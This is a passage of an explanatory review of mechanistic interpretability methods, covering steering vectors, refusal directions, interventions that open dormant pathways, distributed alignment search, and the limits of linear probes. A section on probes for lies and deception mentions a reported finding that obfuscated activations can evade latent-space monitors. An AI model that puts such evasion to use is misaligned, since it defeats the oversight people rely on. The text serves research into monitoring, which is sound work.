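A follow-up analysis added the code vectors at layer 8 while the model processed a different prompt, a question about feeding a cat, and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. These activations pointed in almost the same direction, even though the added vectors were perpendicular. Random vectors gave much less similar activations. Some of the last vectors in the series also gave less similar activations, and these vectors didn't always produce code.

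This supports the view that the vectors are different routes into one mechanism. Layers 9 to 16 make the activations more similar, so the remaining layers receive nearly the same input.

However, the search had selected vectors for producing similar activations at layer 16, so some convergence was inevitable. The search would have rejected any vector that made the model write code through a quite different activation at that layer. The follow-up adds evidence that the convergence extends to a prompt the search didn't use. It doesn't show whether all the ways of making this model write code converge, or whether the 800 routes pass through the same components between layers 8 and 16.

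### The geometry of refusal

Researchers have debated the same question about refusal. Earlier work suggested that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that affect refusal. Each cone contains every combination of several perpendicular directions with weights of zero or more. Two such directions produce a cone that fills a quarter of a plane, and three produce one that fills an eighth of a three-dimensional space.

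The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest directions in a cone had less effect as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen models seemed to support higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions.

A five-dimensional cone is compatible with a single underlying direction. By Bessel's inequality, five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of up to 0.45 with the same direction, compared with 0.035 for the 800 code vectors. Adding more perpendicular directions lowers this limit, which would also explain why the effects weaken.

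Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can mix them. They introduced a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other direction at any layer examined. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusal. Intervening on several together had a larger effect than intervening on one, and they concluded that refusal involves multiple distinct mechanisms.

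The standard doesn't rule out a single mechanism that reads all these directions. Suppose a later layer writes h1 + h2 into a fourth coordinate, h4, without changing h1 or h2. Changing either h1 or h2 doesn't alter the other, and changing both has a larger effect than changing only one. Yet both affect behaviour only through h4. Wollschläger and colleagues note that they optimised all their directions for the same target responses, which may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

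Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, using 11 sets of prompts. These included requests for harmful help, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. For each set, they found a direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on that set. In Gemma-2-9B, these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions linked to safety and content policy tended to form one group, and those linked to missing abilities or information tended to form another.

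The method alone could produce these cosines, so they don't establish that the directions share a component. Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless average were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless average would then be 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories had nothing else in common.

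Steering gives some evidence that the directions have a common effect. In all but one of the 33 combinations of model and direction, adding the direction made the model refuse more often, and refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. At the reported strengths, Gemma refused at least 92 per cent of prompts of both kinds with every direction, but rates this close to the maximum would hide small differences between directions. The direction for questions with missing information was clearly weaker in the other two models, raising refusals only moderately in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

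The refusals differed in wording. One direction produced statements that the model isn't human, another produced brief expressions of confusion, and a third produced disclaimers about professional advice. The effects were therefore alike only at the loosest grade of sameness.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to examine which features were active just before the model's response. They found a small core of features shared across the categories and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few. They suggest that the core determines whether the model refuses and the tail determines how it refuses. If so, the routes partly converge, but some differences between them still affect the text. However, the model may already have settled on a response by the point they examined, and they note that looking at earlier positions would help separate features of the request from features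 of the reply.

### Pathways that interventions open

An intervention can also produce a behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the input to the output.

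Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and copy in part of its activation for the input 5:

| Part copied | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Copying h1 or h2 alone does nothing, but copying the component along (1, 1, 0) works as well as copying h3. The two activations differ by 4 in h1, and projecting this difference onto (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The intervention thus uses variation in h1, which has no effect itself, to activate h2. No input could produce the resulting activation, because h2 is always zero in normal use.

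Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. In each test sentence, two people went somewhere and one of them, named again, gave something to the other. The model had to supply the name that had appeared only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the names, then copied activations between sentences with opposite orders. In the table, a shift of 100 per cent removes the model's average preference for the correct name:

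| Part copied | Shift in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation inside a perceptron layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

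The direction in the perceptron layer had a much larger effect than the layer's whole activation, and removing the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero eliminated most of that effect. We would expect both results if the intervention had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test, and Makelov and colleagues concluded from this and other tests that it does represent the order of the names.

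### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that natural activations generally vary in null-space directions as well as others, so a direction that represents a variable correctly may have a null-space part. Removing that part could make a good direction fail the test.

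Their example is h3 in the three-unit network. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, copying along this remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Copying the component along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for (1, 1, 0), because the network has only one output and so both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) keeps two-fifths of its effect, a larger share than h3 keeps. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify h3 as the genuine direction in this network.

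The two sides partly agree about the example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden coordinates can make (1, 1, 0) play the role of h3, so the distinction between the two pathways is artificial here. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

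They disagree more about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues see an intervention that changes only 4.2 per cent of predictions as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so a consistent shift of about half the preference matters even if the predicted name rarely changes. They add that the distinction between the two pathways is less artificial in real models, because a rotation that exchanged them would have to mix activations from different components.

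### When a part has more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare copying along a learned direction with copying the whole activation at the same place to detect these inflated effects. Copying the whole activation involves no learning, so it shows how much of the difference between two inputs the model itself passes on from that point.

To first order, copying the component along a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

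(g · d)(d · Δ)

where Δ is the difference between the two activations and g is the gradient of the output. If we add this up over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get g · Δ, the effect of copying everything. One direction can therefore have more effect than the whole activation only if the others push the output back.

For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), copying the whole activation has no effect, because the inputs differ only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the output. But as with the dormant pathway, copying along a single direction can change the output: (1, 1)/√2 raises it by 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 0.5. In the three-unit network, copying the whole activation raises the output from 1 to 5, while copying along the direction that raises it most would take it to about 9.3.

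Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS with a standard training objective that rewards ever larger effects. At the last activation before the output, in 14 models, the learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole activation, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to reward matching the whole activation's effect, the median difference between the two effects fell to 3 per cent.

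In six small models, the learned directions had significantly more effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the directions had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the text. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the entire input. Holding attention patterns fixed removed more than half of the directions' total excess effect over copying the whole activation, which means that many of the directions work partly by changing which positions the model attends to.

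The searches for code vectors and refusal cones also optimised for an effect, so they too may have found pathways that the model rarely uses. Joad and colleagues computed their 11 directions as differences between averages, without such a search. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing a prompt could alter how strongly the activations expressed one of their independent directions, so that direction can be reached without an intervention.

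### A test that would separate the two readings

Suppose two vectors at layer 8 both make a model write code. To test whether their effects have merged by layer 16, we could look for one intervention at layer 16 that blocks only the first vector's effect and another that blocks only the second's. If the network has reduced h1 and h2 to their sum by then, and uses nothing else, neither intervention can exist. If separate components still carry h1 and h2, restoring one component to its unsteered value blocks one vector's effect but not the other's.

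An intervention that blocks both vectors would be weaker evidence, because a network may process h1 and h2 separately and add the results later. Removing that sum at layer 16 would also block both vectors. Comparing the activations isn't enough, because the residual stream may preserve differences that no later layer uses.

The test should use vectors selected for the text they produce, not for their activations at layer 16. It should also include prompts unlike those used to find the vectors, since different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour on familiar prompts but not on others. Replacement activations should come from real text where possible, so that the test itself doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

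If researchers can't find an intervention that blocks only one vector, the effects may have merged, or the search may have missed such an intervention. Interventions that selectively block each vector would show that separate pathways exist, but not that the model normally uses them. To test that, researchers would need to copy whole activations between ordinary prompts that do and don't lead to code, and check whether the effect passes through both pathways.

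## Can a better probe close the gap?

A probe may give different readings for two activations that lead to the same behaviour, whether the model has one mechanism for that behaviour or several. One could choose a probe that always gives such activations the same reading, but that reading would then contain no information beyond the behaviour itself.

### What a perfectly matched probe gives up

Let B(h) be the behaviour that an activation h leads to, and let r(h) be the probe's reading. The reading is the same for all activations with the same behaviour exactly when there is a function f such that

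r(h) = f(B(h)) for every activation h

To prove this, suppose first that such an f exists. Then any two activations that lead to behaviour b have the same reading, f(b). Conversely, suppose all the activations in each level set share one reading. Then we can define f(b) as the reading shared by the level set of b, and the equation holds for every h.

In the three-coordinate example, where the output is h1 + h2, a probe that returns h1 + h2 meets this condition, but a probe that returns h1 does not. A probe that always returns 7 also meets it, so the condition alone doesn't make a probe useful.

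If a probe meets the condition, its reading changes only when the behaviour does. But anyone who sees the behaviour and knows f can then work out the reading without examining the activation. The proof doesn't assume a linear probe, so the same trade-off applies to more powerful ones. If the match is only approximate, readings can differ among activations that produce the same behaviour, but only within the allowed error, such as 0.1.

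### Mistakes, lies and early warnings

Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may have represented Sydney as the capital, or represented Canberra as the capital and written "Sydney" anyway. If the behaviour is just the written sentence, a probe perfectly matched to it gives the same reading in both cases. A probe that separates the mistake from the lie must give different readings for activation patterns in the same level set, even though they all produce the same sentence.

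Defining behaviour to include answers to follow-up questions might separate the two cases. The model that lied might then answer "Canberra", while the mistaken model would probably repeat "Sydney". A probe could then match this pattern of answers. But researchers would need to know which follow-up questions distinguish lies from mistakes, and the answers would give them the same information as the probe.

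The probe might still give that information sooner. If a reading at the end of the prompt shows that a model is about to write harmful code, someone can stop it before it writes 500 lines. The trade-off is therefore mild for early warnings but severe for properties that the output doesn't reveal.

If Hu and colleagues are right, then under the strictest grade of sameness each real activation is alone in its level set, so every probe meets the condition on real text. But f may then be no simpler than a list of prompts with the probe's reading for each.

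Deception may also be several properties instead of one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 3.2 percentage points over a baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 10.8 points. The larger figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. However, targeted probes also often beat the baseline on synthetic data when the type of deception was known in advance.

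*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that activation monitors can miss harmful behaviour, though some probe designs are harder to evade than others. It also reports that evading monitors on a complex task reduced the model's performance.

### Changing how the probe is fitted

No remedy can avoid the trade-off, but each can reduce some of the causes of unwanted disagreement:

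| Remedy | What it can reduce | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised or difference-in-means probes | Large weights on quiet, non-robust directions | Strongly varying directions that the model doesn't use |
| Probes at several layers | Reliance on differences that later layers remove | Unused information that persists to the last layer |
| Tracing a probe through circuits | Unused features and interference | Whatever the tracing method misses |
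| Using weights as well as activations | Confusion between used and spare directions | Uncertainty about what the used directions mean |
| Fitting directions to interventions | Directions with no effect on the output | Effects that only the intervention creates |

For regularised probes, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes interventions most successful, not the one that gives the most accurate readings.

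An ordinary probe maximises how well its reading predicts the label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the difference between two class averages as maximising this predictivity times the reading's variance. If we measure predictivity by squared correlation, the product is the squared covariance between the reading and the label, divided by the label's variance. Among directions of length 1, the covariance is greatest along the difference in averages.

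But activations can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting the output. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0, 5) and (−1, 0, −5), and the output is again h1 + h2. The difference in averages is (2, 0, 10), which is about 82° from the output's gradient because the classes differ most in h3. By the m/sin θ condition, the shortest change that shifts this probe's reading without affecting the output is only 1 per cent longer than it would be if the output were allowed to change.

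Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each direction is proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

where μ1 and μ0 are the class averages, Σ measures how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference in averages, and a small one adjusts it more strongly for the variation. To compare steering fairly, they chose strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

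For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in averages than the best probing directions were. In tests at ten layers, the best steering direction lay at least as far towards the difference in averages as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference in averages, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers matched the texts used for probing and steering.

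Even a perfect probe direction need not be the best one for steering. Suppose an activation is a·(1, 0) + b·(0.6, 0.8), where a and b are the strengths of two overlapping features. A probe along (1, −0.75) measures a exactly, because that direction is perpendicular to the second feature. But to raise a without changing b, we must add a multiple of (1, 0), which is 37° away from the probe direction. So even if steering along a probe's direction has a weak effect, the model may still use what the probe measures.

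### Reading several layers

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes falsehood probes that read six layers, from 30 to 90 per cent of the way through the model. The linear version fits a separate probe at each layer.

Reading later layers doesn't add information about an activation. If the activations at other positions stay fixed, the earliest of the six activations determines the later ones at the same position. A small change δ in it changes the activation at layer l by about J_l δ, where J_l is the Jacobian from the earliest layer to layer l. If the probe at layer l has direction w_l, the sum of all six readings changes by

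(Σ J_lᵀ w_l) · δ

For small changes, the sum therefore acts like one probe at the earliest layer, although its direction depends on the prompt. This direction may be closer to the behaviour's gradient than any fixed direction, but nothing guarantees it.

Keeping the six readings separate is more informative than combining them. If an early probe distinguishes two activations and a late one doesn't, later layers may have removed the difference, as they do on a plateau. If both probes distinguish them, the model may still not use the difference, because the residual stream can carry an unused difference to the last layer. Later readings also give less warning.

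Across the 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, system prompt design explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, substantially more than the choice of layer or training data did. The choice of layer may therefore not be the main problem either.

### Tracing a probe back through the model

Another approach traces which features contribute to a probe's score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that replaces each multilayer perceptron with a transcoder, a network that approximates the perceptron's output as a sum of a few learned features. The method then follows the features' contributions to the probe's score, producing a graph for each prompt. A second graph traces contributions to the most likely next token.

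The researchers removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both, and measured the probe's score and how often the next token changed. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
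| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate computations detect a concept and produce the next token. But the way features were selected makes much of this contrast likely, because a feature appears in only one graph when the tracing method found that it mattered little for the other target. The results are therefore good evidence that the tracing works but weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. The shared features also affected both probe scores more than did the features found only in the probe's graph, especially for truthfulness. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph barely changed that probe's score.

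The shape of the graphs also predicted probe accuracy at different layers, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based on the layer alone. This could help researchers choose which layer to probe.

Tracing is most useful for diagnosis. If a probe's reading depends mostly on features unrelated to its label, the cause may be interference or a coincidence in the training examples. But a probe isn't necessarily faulty because it relies on features that don't affect the next token. Palit and colleagues give the example of a neutral report that quotes toxic language and continues with the word "removed". A toxicity probe should respond to the quotation even though the next word is harmless.

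### Are activations enough?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, questions whether activations alone can show what a model uses. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. Four examples show how someone who studies each layer's activations in isolation could confuse them:

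- A model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated. Its activations follow the curve although no later computation uses it.
- Some activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. A sparse autoencoder might describe the curve with 500 features, while the model uses 100 that describe most of it more coarsely and a few important parts more finely.
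- A model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder would instead learn four combinations such as "red square", because only one of them is active at a time.
- Ten ReLU units together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of them, but nothing in their activations marks that sum as special.

The last example resembles the problem of spare dimensions. Nobody could tell from the activations (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 5) alone that h3 has no effect, but it is clear from the next layer's weights, (1, 1, 0), because the weight on h3 is zero. A real layer is much harder to analyse. The post describes 40,000 units that compute 80,000 functions, with ten units for each function, so the relevant directions overlap.

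The Apollo researchers suggested three remedies. The first is to guess the structure of the model's computations in advance, but researchers hoped to learn that structure from the activations. The second is to use activations or gradients from several layers, although the Apollo researchers doubted that any public method of this kind could handle all four examples. The third is to divide the weights directly into circuits, which Apollo was trying when the post appeared.

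Several readers replied that these examples didn't justify the title. Some said researchers could study activations first, then intervene to find out which features mattered. One response was that we often don't know what the correct result of an intervention should be, and that a direction close to the right one might also pass the test. Another reader used gradients to recover the important direction in the x² example. This supports the post's main argument, because gradients contain information about later computations that activations lack.

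Another objection was that a different set of features can still be useful, because researchers can work out the effect of "red" from the effects of "red square" and "red circle". One answer was that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information but are hard to interpret. In the end, the post's defenders accepted that they had no decisive argument against starting from activations.

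Another reply was that knowing all the weights of a classifier that separates A from B doesn't show whether the classifier is safe unless we know what A and B are. Weights can help a researcher find which directions affect the output, but the researcher still needs data to interpret them. Even a complete description of the behaviour map wouldn't show whether a false sentence was a mistake or a lie if both led to the same behaviour.

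### Fitting directions to interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests directions by intervention while searching for them, which is the most direct way to avoid directions that don't affect the model's behaviour. But the researcher has to specify what effect the intervention should have. If a mistake and a lie produce the same sentence, swapping the property between them should leave that sentence unchanged, so the researcher needs some other behaviour that distinguishes them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

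The function that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm poses a more general problem. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for the order of two names. Researchers copy this variable's value from one input to another in the algorithm, copy the corresponding part of the activation in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The share of cases that agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. They find the corresponding part with an alignment map, a reversible function that gives the activation new coordinates. DAS normally uses a rotation as this map.

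Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function may serve as the alignment map, any algorithm for a task can match any network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
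- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign one to each variable in the algorithm and leave at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Different inputs produce different activations, so each activation contains all the information in its input. The map can put the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the remaining information in others. When an intervention changes that coordinate, the map can translate the new combination into an activation that gives the algorithm's answer, which exists by the third assumption. The map itself is carrying out the algorithm, so a perfect match is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

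The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can. They first used a small network that received four vectors and computed whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the network's match with two proposed algorithms became much worse at the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, and the most complex map exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even when the network had random weights. A third algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

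They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Before training, when their weights were random, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest models could also be aligned with it after training, although they never learned the task. These networks don't meet the theorem's last assumption, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. In the largest model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained.

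The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that weren't in the training examples. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, although it doesn't determine how complex a map should be. The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss information the model stores non-linearly, while a sufficiently flexible one can find an algorithm the model doesn't use.

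*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no pretrained large language model was then known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Restricting the maps to linear ones may therefore lose little, but researchers have mostly searched with linear maps, which would miss non-linear representations.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. Unlike a dormant pathway, the second direction may be active in normal use.

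For example, suppose h1 is 1 when the ones digits in an addition problem require a carry and −1 when they don't, but later layers ignore h1. Suppose h2 is normally 0, and later layers add 10 to the answer if h2 is above 1 and subtract 10 if it is below −1. We can use a linear map to define "copying the carry" so that h2 changes by the same amount as h1. Copying from a problem without a carry into one with a carry then lowers both coordinates by 2, and the answer falls by 10. We would expect the same result if the model used h1 to carry.

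One theorem guarantees a suitable linear map whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, relative to the change needed in the output. The two directions can be perpendicular and unrelated. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

The researchers found such a map in Pythia-1B that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They found another in Llama-3.1-8B that appeared to identify the carry in two-digit addition. Both maps were rotations followed by a linear change to just two coordinates.

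To examine the maps, they moved activations to different points in these two dimensions and recorded the output. For subject-verb agreement, the original activations for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms. For the supposed carry feature, both groups of activations lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

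Removing the two dimensions lowered Llama's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on the supposed carry feature, although other parts of the model could have compensated for its removal.
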